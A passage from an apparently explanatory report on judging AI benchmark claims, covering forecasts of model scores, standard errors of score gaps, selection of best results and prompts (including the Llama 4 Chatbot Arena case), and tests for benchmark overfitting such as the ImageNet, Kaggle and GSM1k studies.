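OpenAI made this forecast before GPT-4 was finished, and it was mostly accurate, but it was narrow. The method needs small models to solve every problem at least occasionally, so OpenAI excluded the hardest problems, where a larger model's results are most likely to be surprising. The forecasts covered groups of problems on a logarithmic scale, not the 67% that OpenAI published as GPT-4's HumanEval score. OpenAI also ran and scored the test itself. The company wrote that it hoped registering such predictions would become a common goal in the field.

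Later work suggests that HumanEval was a favourable case. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data on whether results from small models predict the task performance of larger ones. The straight-line trend that such forecasts rely on fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Small, apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

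*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) argues that test scores are hard to predict partly because of how multiple-choice tests are marked. A model assigns a probability to each option, and its answer is the option with the highest probability. If the right answer has 40%, the model passes when the three wrong options have 20% each, but fails when one of them has 45%. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one.

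Developers can predict their own models' abilities better than outsiders comparing several companies can, because developers can keep the training data the same across models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews evidence that a model's pretraining loss (its average error at predicting text) tracks its abilities closely, even across different sizes and designs, provided the training data stays the same. This advantage shrinks after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training can shift results substantially without any change in the computing power spent on pretraining.

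### Predicting from other benchmarks

Forecasting was easier for Heron's developer, which already had a finished model and a set of scores for it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Three-quarters of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. They found that two numbers per model account for most of the variation in the published scores. One measures general ability, and the other measures whether the model is relatively better at tasks such as coding and long documents or at competition mathematics and web research. Their program, BenchPress, estimates both numbers from whatever scores a model has and uses them to predict the missing ones.

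To test the prediction method, researchers hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them. Half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the true score. When two models were at least five points apart, the predicted scores ranked them correctly 92% of the time.

A harder trial used 27 newer models, and BenchPress learned only from models released before each one. The typical error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The 2.6 figure understates the error because Zeng and Papailiopoulos count each known score as a prediction with zero error. For a model with 21 scores, the minimum for the trial, ten of the 21 errors are therefore automatically zero. The earlier test's median error of 4.6 points is a safer guide because it covers only hidden scores, though half of the errors were larger.

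They also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the same hidden scores from the results of five similar models. Its typical error was 3.5 points with the names of the model and benchmark, and 4.7 without them. The names presumably helped because GPT-5.5 already had information about the models' reputations and perhaps some of their scores. This would be a flaw in a control group, since the forecaster might be recalling a score instead of predicting it, but that can't happen with a test nobody has run yet.

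So an outsider using a cheap, automatic method can often predict a score on an established benchmark to within about five points. By comparison, 11 points looks poor, though the comparison does not quite fit Heron. BenchPress relies on other models' results on the same benchmark, and the study kept only benchmarks with at least eight results. It could not predict a score on a new set of questions until the tester had run several other models on them.

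BenchPress also predicts the scores that would appear in the public record, much of which comes from developers. If developers' published scores tend to be inflated by overfitting, BenchPress will reproduce the inflation. It would be a fair baseline for judging predictions of reported scores, but it might do worse at predicting independent ones.

### Predicting from a description

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI models can predict a test score from a description of the test, which is all a forecaster has before anyone runs it. They gathered 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, wrote a description of each test without its name or any results, and asked AI models to predict the score on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared these predictions with a baseline that always guessed the average of all the scores. This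 gives the baseline a slight advantage, since no real forecaster would know that average.

| Forecaster | Scores to predict | Average miss | Average miss from guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 767 from 2023–24 | 14.7 points | 21.4 points |
| GPT-5 | 1,523 from 2025 | 14.8 points | 23.0 points |
| Seven doctoral students | 140 | 19.6 points | 21.7 points |
| GPT-5 with web search | 79 newly released | 14.1 points | 25.5 points |

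The 79 newly released results provide the best test of whether the model was forecasting or recalling published results. Park and colleagues collected them as the papers appeared, obtained the forecasts before outside search engines had indexed the papers, and threw out any forecast where the model had found the paper anyway. Accuracy held up, so GPT-5 was not just recalling results. On the 23 results where it reported more than 50% confidence, its forecasts were off by an average of 9.3 points.

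The students specialised in language processing and machine learning, but they barely beat the baseline. With seven people making twenty forecasts each, the study is only a pilot, though it gives some support to Chan's worry that people may be bad at forecasting.

Heron's developer had a reported score of 80% for the same model on a similar test, but the students and GPT-5 had no such score. The developer's 11-point miss is therefore not a good result just because predictions made from a description alone missed by an average of 14 points.

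The order of difficulty was easier to predict than exact scores. Given two versions of a test that differed only in which part of the questions they used, GPT-5 picked the harder one well over half the time, and more often when the real difference was large. A regulator could therefore ask the developer to rank several new tests by difficulty as well as predict percentage scores.

Park and colleagues went through the 100 largest misses by hand. About a third of these forecasts stayed too close to the score that random guessing would give. Another third underestimated how errors build up over several steps of reasoning, and 22% wrongly assumed that a model's general ability would carry over evenly to the task. A developer could easily make that last mistake by reading "difficult science questions" and expecting a model to repeat the 80% it scored last month.

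### Predicting individual questions

Question-by-question forecasts leave less room for luck than a single total, and the results so far are discouraging.

Pacchiardi and colleagues trained twelve simple predictors for each of 41 models, using the text of questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and whether the model had answered them correctly. Each predictor then estimated the model's probability of success on new questions from the same benchmark. Most did only slightly better or slightly worse than always giving the model's average success rate. The best reached about 0.15 on Winkler's scale, where 1 is perfect. Forecasts were even worse on questions from a different benchmark, and different methods did best there.

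Outsiders do no better at predicting a model's performance. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a public challenge that the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran in 2024, in which participants did only slightly better than guessing when they predicted which questions GPT-4 would get right.

Some attempts have done better. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a trained predictor that identified nearly half of a model's failures in advance, so the model didn't need to be run on those questions. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's rating of its own skill, given a description of a task, was a comparatively unreliable guide to its success. It also warns that good results on some parts of a dataset often fail to carry over to another part.

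The predictors in *PredictaBoard* were simple and used only the wording of the questions. A developer can examine the model's internal workings, knows what it trained on, and has probably seen thousands of its mistakes, so it ought to do better, but no public experiment shows by how much. Until one does, a regulator using Chan's question-by-question format should expect many honest developers to score close to a predictor that always answers "yes".

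### Forecasting models that do not exist yet

Much of the public argument about AI forecasting is about a different problem, which is predicting how well the best model will do at some future date. The writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of such forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He says he predicted in August 2025 that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also expected 23% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but the best model had reached 53% a year before that. Both forecasts were higher than most other people's.

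Todd's 62-point miss is hard to compare with the smaller error by Heron's developer because they were predicting different things. Todd had to guess which models companies would build, how much they would spend and whether new training methods would work, while Heron already existed when its developer made a prediction. Todd attributes his errors to misjudging trends, not to misunderstanding a particular model. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also assumed that the rate of progress that raised a score from 2% to 4% would later raise it from 10% to 12%, when steady progress would have doubled it again to 20%.

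Such forecasts are not always too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers in a survey with the results at the end of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, though the forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. They later raised that estimate to about 75%.

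Todd found in his review that company leaders, who can see unreleased models, tended to be slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. This is some evidence that insiders see further ahead than outsiders, but we can infer little from it about whether they can predict a finished model's score on an unfamiliar test.

Sometimes a measurement is too imprecise to show whether a forecast was right. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best model would have a roughly 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours (her median estimate). Within weeks, a new model was measured at about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative. But the 95% interval for that measurement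 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so her 24-hour forecast was well within it.

### When a miss reflects on the developer

Heron's regulator most needs other people's forecasts of the same model on the same questions. Suppose it gave ten outsiders the description and every published score for Heron, and their median forecast was 69%. The developer would then have done worse than people who knew less, and the most likely explanations are that it misunderstood its model or was biased in the model's favor. If the outsiders had said 78%, the developer's 77% would be an ordinary forecast. Its error would then suggest that the description was misleading, or that nobody could have predicted the test result from the available evidence.

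Comparing how well developers forecast their own models can't show whether a large error is due to the developer or the model. If other developers' forecasts are also about ten points too high, there is no reason to single out Heron's developer. If they miss by only two or three points, Heron's 11-point error is unusual, but the model may still be the reason. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that prediction error varied about fortyfold from one model to another, and that stronger models and models that resemble others were easier to predict. A developer with an unusual model therefore has a harder forecasting problem than its competitors, and only outsiders' attempts to predict that same model can show how much harder.

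This kind of control group need not cost much. GPT-5 beat the doctoral students when working from the same descriptions, and a regulator could have several current AI models do the task in an afternoon. The regulator would have to make sure the models couldn't see the new questions or any results, and it should publish their forecasts whether or not they reflect badly on anyone.

One inaccurate prediction is weak evidence about a developer, partly because a test has a limited number of questions and chance can affect the score. If a developer repeatedly predicts results less accurately than informed outsiders, the regulator has good reason to discount the developer's assurances about untested uses. If the outsiders' predictions are repeatedly just as far off, penalising the developer would be unfair and would teach it little. The regulator should instead distrust all extrapolations from old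 scores to new tasks, including its own, and ask for more direct testing before release.

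## How large must a gap be before it is more than chance or selection?

Heron scored 66% on 100 new questions, but another 100 of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different score, perhaps 62% or 71%. Part of any gap can come from this kind of luck, and part from a developer publishing the best of several results. Anyone can estimate both effects before looking for another cause, such as overfitting.

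### The standard error of a gap

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between that score and the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For a model that answers a share p of n unrelated questions correctly, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

Heron scored 66% on 100 questions, with a standard error of 4.7 points. A score falls within two standard errors of its long-run value about 95% of the time, so Heron's real success rate on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 75%. The forecast of 77% is just outside that range.

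A gap between two measured scores is less certain than either score, because both contain luck. If the two parties used separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Suppose a developer reports 70% and a tester measures 62%, each on its own set of 200 questions. The standard error of the gap is 4.7 points, so a gap of 8 points is about 1.7 standard errors. If the model were equally good at both sets, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time. With 1,000 questions in each set, the standard error falls to 2.1 points and the same gap is about 3.8 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large less than once in 5,000 comparisons.

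### Shared questions, related questions and repeated runs

A rerun on the same questions removes one source of luck, since neither party can have drawn an easier set. The standard error then depends on how often the two runs disagree. If only the developer's run was right on b questions and only the tester's on c, it is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

Suppose the scores of 70% and 62% come from the same 200 questions. If 20 questions were answered correctly only in the first run and 4 only in the second, the gap is 3.4 standard errors. If those counts are 38 and 22, the gap is still 8 points but only 2.1 standard errors, because the runs disagree on 60 questions instead of 24. A reader needs the results for each question to work this out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that developers publish standard errors with their scores, and paired differences when they compare several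 models.

When questions are related, the simple formula understates the uncertainty in a score. A test might ask five questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may fail all five. If questions come in groups of m and results within each group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 1.7, so the 8-point gap on separate sets of 200 questions equals 1.0 standard errors instead of 1.7.

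Repeated answers to the same question also form a group. A tester who asks 200 questions five times each has 1,000 answers but only 200 questions. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing test results, warns that standard errors can more than triple when they account for such repetition.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one model can get different scores on the same questions. A model that always solves 100 of 200 questions, never solves 20, and solves the other 80 half the time will average 70%, but two runs will typically differ by about three points. If the developer and the tester each average ten runs, the typical difference falls to one point. Extra runs help less when the tester uses new questions. Ten runs would cut the standard error of the 70% score only from 3.2 points to 2.4, because the score would still depend on which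 questions the tester happened to choose.

The same reasoning applies to the ten-point gap between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, since both used the same questions. Epoch ran the test 16 times. Even if Anthropic ran it only once, the gap is at least 2.8 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. That fits Epoch's view that the settings differed.

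Published standard errors often leave out some of these effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that published standard errors are typically 40 to 60% too small. If so, a gap that appears to be 3.8 standard errors is really between 1.5 and 2.3.

### The best of many results

These formulas apply only if the developer published whatever result it got. Suppose the developer instead tests 27 versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 70%, on separate sets of 200 questions, and publishes only the best score. That score should be about two standard errors above the true rate, at 76.5%. The chosen version is no better than the other 26, so an outside tester should expect it to score 70% on new questions. The expected gap is therefore +6.5 points, even though the developer reported the score accurately.

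| Equally good versions tried | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | On 200 questions | On 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 1.5 | 5.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 6.5 points | 2.9 points |
| 50 | 2.2 | 7.3 points | 3.3 points |

*Expected inflation for a model with a true success rate of 70%.*

The excess is smaller when all the versions answer the same questions, because an unusually easy or hard set affects all their scores. If they behave like the model that has a 50% chance of solving each of 80 of its 200 questions, the best of 27 should score about 4.5 points too high instead of 6.5. A company that chooses which benchmarks to publish benefits from the same selection effect.

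### Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena ranking

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. A statistical model converts the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 17 points should win about 52%.

Meta's April 2025 announcement of its Llama 4 models, *The Llama 4 herd*, gave an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, that was slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but testers noticed that the ranked version was not the one people could download.

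The ranking's operators released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* describes that version's answers as long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The operators wrote, in a statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. They then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd according to a social media post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

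The score of 1417 was real, and Meta attributed it to an experimental version. But anyone who downloaded Maverick got a different model, so more votes would not have closed the gap. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

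Later in April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, estimated how many unreleased models developers had been testing on the ranking. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on it. They collected 5,864 contests between January and March and asked the anonymous models who had made them. On the main ranking they counted 27 unreleased models from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon, but none from universities. They counted another 16 from Meta on the ranking for image tasks. These counts are approximate, because models can name the wrong developer and the researchers could not identify who made 14 others. The ranking published scores only for models that their developers released, so a developer could test many versions and release the one that did best.

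Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit of testing several versions of a model, using a simulation and real entries. In the simulation, testing 20 versions of varying quality raised the best score by about 50 points. The original simulation gave about 100, a figure that still appears in the paper's summary. The simulation also showed that a weaker family of models with many entries could overtake a stronger family with one. On the real ranking, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

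The identical copies show that luck can move a model several places, but a difference of 17 points is unremarkable because each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, the difference is about 1.1 standard errors.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* also pointed to the overlapping margins and disputed the simulation. According to LMArena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve, and its result depended entirely on how wide the researchers made the curve. In LMArena's own simulation of identical models, the best of 50 gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes. The note adds that real differences between versions are not a problem, since a benchmark should help a developer find its best model.

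The two sides hardly disagree about how much chance alone can inflate a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates in its appendix that picking the best-scoring of 50 identical versions, with 3,000 votes each, inflates the score by about 18 points. That estimate is somewhat high because it uses an approximation, √(2 ln N), that overstates the inflation when there are few versions. For 27 versions, the approximation gives 2.6 standard errors instead of 2.0. The exact calculation gives about 14 points for 50 identical versions and 13 for 27.

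The larger figures come from versions that really differ. In another example from the appendix, the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The best of 50 would then lead the average by about 47 points, and about 43 of those would remain in a fresh vote. LMArena is right that most of such a gain would be real, in the sense that voters do prefer that version, but this doesn't show whether the version is better at anything else.

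Singh and colleagues had no access to the scores of Meta's 27 versions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 1417 score was luck. Thirteen points would probably account for a drop of only a few places in the ranking, not a fall to 32nd, so most of that fall must come from the difference between the two models.

LMArena tries to correct for luck by collecting new votes. Under its May 2025 policy, if a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, the released model's score is "provisional" until it receives 2,000 new votes after release. A developer that tested exactly ten versions avoids the label, although the best score among ten identical versions should still be about 10 points too high by chance. The policy does not mention discarding the earlier votes. If the ranking keeps them, a model with 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones would retain about three-fifths of the inflation.

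LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It wrote that any developer could test several versions if there was capacity, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models. Its first reply, which did not address the hidden scores of withdrawn versions, disappointed Willison. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score and to limit how many versions a developer could test, for example to three at a time. Even publishing only the number of versions tested would help readers estimate how much luck had inflated a score.

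Developers also receive voters' requests, which they can use for training, and entering more models brings in more requests. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the ranking's data, while 83 openly downloadable models together had received 30%. They also trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a Llama model on 500 Arena requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objected that an AI judge had marked those 500 answers, so the experiment did not measure gains on the ranking itself. The objection is fair, but the gain was still large and did not carry over to MMLU.

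The paper's last criticism is that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, though the operators listed only 47 as retired. Visitors' requests change over time, so a retired model's score can become a poor basis for comparing it with newer models. LMArena promised a public list of retired models.

### Choosing among prompts

A developer can also keep the model fixed and search for a favourable prompt. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can find passages with similar meanings. Many take a short instruction with each text. The widely used benchmark MTEB runs each task with only one instruction, which the developer may choose.

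Kostiuk and Enevoldsen had AI models write about 40 plausible instructions for each of 11 tasks. They tested six embedding models with every instruction and compared the scores with the published ones. For most of the models, the published scores tended to be above the median score for the plausible instructions, so a user who writes a new instruction should usually expect a score lower than the published one.

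Some published scores were too low. Three models from the BGE family scored much lower on several tasks with their default instruction than with most alternatives. The default instruction was to represent a sentence "for searching relevant passages", even when the task was to classify the sentiment of tweets. The choice of instruction usually had a moderate effect, with a standard deviation across instructions that was typically 2 to 6% of the average score, but this reached 30 to 45% for BGE models on some tasks.

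The effect on rankings is less certain. When one BGE model used its best instructions and the other models kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. But when the researchers repeatedly resampled the tasks and instructions, its average rank improved only from 4.1 to 3.9. Any of the six models could rank first if it used its best instructions and the others used their worst, but a developer does not normally control its rivals' instructions.

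Different prompts can have effects on scores that persist when a test is rerun, unlike the differences among 27 identical versions. A tester who copies the developer's prompt should get close to the published score, so a successful rerun would not reveal that the developer had selected the prompt. The study covered only small models and English text, so it does not show how large the effect is for the leading chat models.

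### Setting the tolerance before the test

Once the result is known, a developer can dismiss an 8-point gap as noise and a tester can call it damning. They can prevent this argument by agreeing on a rule beforehand:

1. Name the exact model version, the benchmarks, the harness, and the number of questions and runs.
2. Record how many versions and prompts the developer tried before choosing its reported score. If it tried more than one, retest the chosen version on fresh questions and use that score as the developer's figure.
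3. Set the tolerance, which is the largest gap in points that would make no practical difference.
4. Decide how to calculate the standard error, including how to treat related questions and repeated runs.
5. After the test, take the gap plus or minus two standard errors. If the whole range is above the tolerance, the developer's figure was too high. If the whole range is below minus the tolerance, it was too low. If the whole range is within the tolerance on either side of zero, the figures agree. Any other result is undecided.

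*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also fixes its bounds in advance. As a check, it compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. If a method often finds a large gap between them, its standard error is too small.

If the two sides agree to tolerate a gap of five points, separate sets of 200 questions are too small to show whether the gap between 70% and 62% exceeds that tolerance, because the range runs from −1 to 17 points. With sets of 1,000, the range is 4 to 12 points, so the gap is clearly more than chance but may still be within the tolerance. Each side would need about 2,000 questions to settle that.

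Checking a forecast takes fewer questions than comparing two measured scores, because only the independent score contains sampling error. Heron's forecast was 11 points too high on the test, and the true gap is plausibly between about 1.5 and 20.5 points. The regulator can conclude that the forecast was too high, but not that it was more than five points too high. The same result on about 250 questions would have been enough to show that.

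Naming the benchmarks in advance also restrains the tester. Someone who independently checks 20 perfectly accurate scores has about a 60% chance of finding at least one gap larger than two standard errors, and could publicise only that one. A tester could also keep adding questions until the range happened to lie entirely beyond the tolerance. The agreement should therefore fix how many questions the tester may add after an undecided result, and what the two sides will report if the result is still undecided.

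## When does a gap show overfitting?

When neither chance nor picking the best of many results can explain a gap, people usually suspect overfitting. The outside tester measured 78% for Heron on the old questions and 66% on the new ones, with the same harness. The 12-point drop is evidence of overfitting only if the new questions are no harder than the old ones, or if Heron still dropped further than comparable models after the tester corrected for the difference in difficulty.

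### Comparing Heron with other models

Suppose the tester gives both sets of questions to several other models, and these reference models lose 7 points on average. Then

Heron's drop − average drop of the reference models = 12 − 7 = 5 points

Harder questions probably account for the 7 points, which leaves 5 that overfitting might explain. Heron stands out if every reference model lost between 6 and 8 points, but not if their losses ranged from 1 to 13. The number of questions also matters. Heron's 66% came from 100 questions and has a standard error of 4.7 points. Some of that error cancels out because the reference models answered the same questions, but usually not enough to make 5 points convincing. With 1,000 questions in each set, 5 points would be about 2.5 standard errors, before allowing for uncertainty in the other models' average.

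Subtracting an average works only if the reference models start from scores similar to Heron's, because harder questions don't lower every model's score by the same number of points. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) instead runs about 20 reference models on both tests and fits a curve that predicts a model's score on the old test from its score on the new one. It then compares the suspected model's actual score on the old test with the prediction.

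In their illustration, a model scores 72% on the old test and 60% on the new one, a 12-point drop like Heron's. But the new test is much easier. Reference models that score 60% on it typically score only 37% on the old test, so the model's old score is 35 points too high, and the 12-point drop reflects only about a third of that excess.

The kind of new test also affects what a drop means. A model that fails reworded versions of the old questions has probably memorised their wording. If it can answer the reworded versions but fails new questions of the same type, it has learned the particular questions in the old test. A drop on a different benchmark for the same skill is weaker evidence of overfitting, since the two benchmarks may not measure the same thing. Dekoninck and colleagues tried their method on models deliberately trained on test questions or rewordings of them. It detected 98%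 of the models with inflated scores when it used new questions and 89% when it used reworded ones. Accidental exposure to a few questions would probably be harder to detect.

The reference models may be overfitted too. If they had been trained on the same leaked questions as Heron, part of their 7-point loss would also come from overfitting, and subtracting that loss from Heron's would hide some of Heron's overfitting. Dekoninck and colleagues accept this because it makes false accusations less likely. The comparison also cannot detect a fault that every model shares equally.

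### From a large gap to a probability

Suppose that 20% of models are overfitted, and that a large gap appears in 60% of those and in 15% of the rest. Among 100 models, the numbers would be:

| | Large gap | No large gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Not overfitted | 12 | 68 | 80 |

Of the 24 models with a large gap, 12 are overfitted. A large gap therefore raises the probability of overfitting from 20% to 50%:

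(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 50%

An accusation of overfitting based only on a large gap would be wrong half the time, even though large gaps are four times as common among overfitted models as among the rest. Of the 76 models without a large gap, 8 are overfitted, so the absence of a large gap lowers the probability of overfitting to about 11%.

The false alarms come from models that have a large gap for some other reason, such as harder new questions. Comparison with reference models should remove many of them. If it cut the rate of false alarms from 15% to 5%, only 4 sound models would still look suspicious, and the probability of overfitting would rise to 75%. That probability also depends on how many models are overfitted in the first place. If only 5% were, a large gap without the comparison would raise the probability to just 17%. Nobody knows the true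 share, so people who assume different shares can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same gap.

### The rebuilt image tests of 2019

Researchers had worried for years that reusing the same test sets was producing overfitted models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by running a decade's worth of models on their rebuilt ImageNet test, which had 10,000 images, and on a new 2,000-image test for CIFAR-10, another image-recognition benchmark. People had used both original benchmarks intensively for almost ten years.

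Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on new ImageNet images and by 3 to 15 points on new CIFAR-10 images. Recht and colleagues considered three possible causes: tuning on the old test, a difference in difficulty between the old and new images, and chance in drawing the new sample. With 10,000 images, chance could explain only about one point of the drop.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" compares models with one another to separate the effect of tuning from the difficulty of the new tests. Later models lost the least on the new tests. They came from longer tuning on the old tests, so they should have lost the most if tuning had inflated the scores. On ImageNet, the best model on the old test fell 10.7 points, from 82.9% to 72.2%, while the older AlexNet fell 12.5 points, from 56.5% to 44.0%. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 2.9 points and the weakest lost 12.5. Each point gained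 on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test.

Difficulty was therefore the likelier cause, and another experiment showed how easily it could vary. Recht and colleagues had asked online workers to pick out the images that matched a category, and recorded how many workers chose each one. They then built three versions of the ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labelled images. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the version that matched the old images in how often workers chose them, but rose by 2.1 points on the version that used the images workers chose most often. The method of selecting images changed average accuracy by about 14 points, more than Heron's whole drop.

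The matching was biased. Only about ten workers had judged each new image, so some images seemed clearer than they were by chance, and the new test ended up harder than intended. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the images again and corrected for the bias. This left only about 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5, of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained.

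Some of that remainder could still be overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledged that if tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount, their comparison would not have revealed it. Detecting that would require a second test set drawn at random from the same pool of images as the first.

### The Kaggle competitions

The website Kaggle secretly divides each competition's test examples into two parts, usually at random. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and their scores on the private part decide the winner. Since the two parts are normally equally difficult, a public score higher than the private one suggests that contestants have overfitted their models to the public part.

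Also in 2019, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions and found little overfitting. The two scores agreed closely even in a competition with more than 35,000 submissions. In the four largest competitions scored by accuracy, the typical discrepancy among the top tenth of submissions was at most about one point, and in one of the four the private scores were higher.

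Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had larger gaps, but each had an unusual test. In one, the organisers did not divide the data randomly. Another had about 4,000 examples, all brain recordings from just seven people. In the other three, the public or private part of the test had between 90 and 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against this kind of overfitting.

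### Why reusing a test did so little harm

The size of the tests explains much of this, since luck affects scores less on a large test. If 1,000 unrelated models each had a true success rate of 70%, the best score among them should be only about 1.5 points too high on a test of 10,000 questions, but more than 10 points too high on a test of 200.

Real models also resemble one another. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that image models make many of the same mistakes, so testing another one raises the chance of a lucky high score less than it would if the models were unrelated. Recht and colleagues add that researchers can try only the models that standard training methods produce, a much smaller range than all possible models.

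Another explanation they mention is the way researchers use scores. If people build on a new result only when it clearly beats the previous best, they learn little about the test from failed attempts. A competition organiser can enforce this with an algorithm called the Ladder, which limits the feedback contestants receive. The research community may have been doing something similar without planning to. Recht and colleagues had little evidence for choosing between this explanation and the previous one.

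These findings are not very reassuring about language models. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions and SWE-bench Verified has 500, far below the suggested 10,000. The Kaggle contestants also never received the test answers, and the image models normally learned from a fixed training set that excluded the test images. A language model may have been trained on the test questions and answers, which would raise its score much more directly than repeated tuning.

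### New arithmetic questions in 2024

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) used a similar method to rebuild GSM8k, a language-model benchmark of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The researchers, who worked at the data company Scale AI, had people write 1,205 similar problems without help from any AI model. They called the new set GSM1k and kept it private.

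"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" controls for difficulty more thoroughly than most tests do. Its new problems match GSM8k's in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People shown four GSM8k problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new problems may have been slightly easier. Two models trained only on data from before GSM8k's release did about equally well on both sets, but both were weak, so this was a rough check.

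The worst models lost 8 points on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Zhang and colleagues also found that models more likely to produce the text of the old problems tended to have larger drops (the squared rank correlation was 0.36), which would be expected if some had partly memorised the benchmark. This is better evidence of overfitting than the drops alone, because harder new problems would not produce this correlation.

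An overfitted model could still be capable. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral removed test questions only from its largest model's training data. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic properly even if it has seen the questions.

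So a model can be contaminated without its score being inflated much. The best models were also scoring around 95% on GSM8k by mid-2024, which left little room for inflation. Their small drops are weaker evidence about harder benchmarks, where remembering answers can raise a score more because models can solve fewer of the problems.

### Memory and SWE-bench Verified

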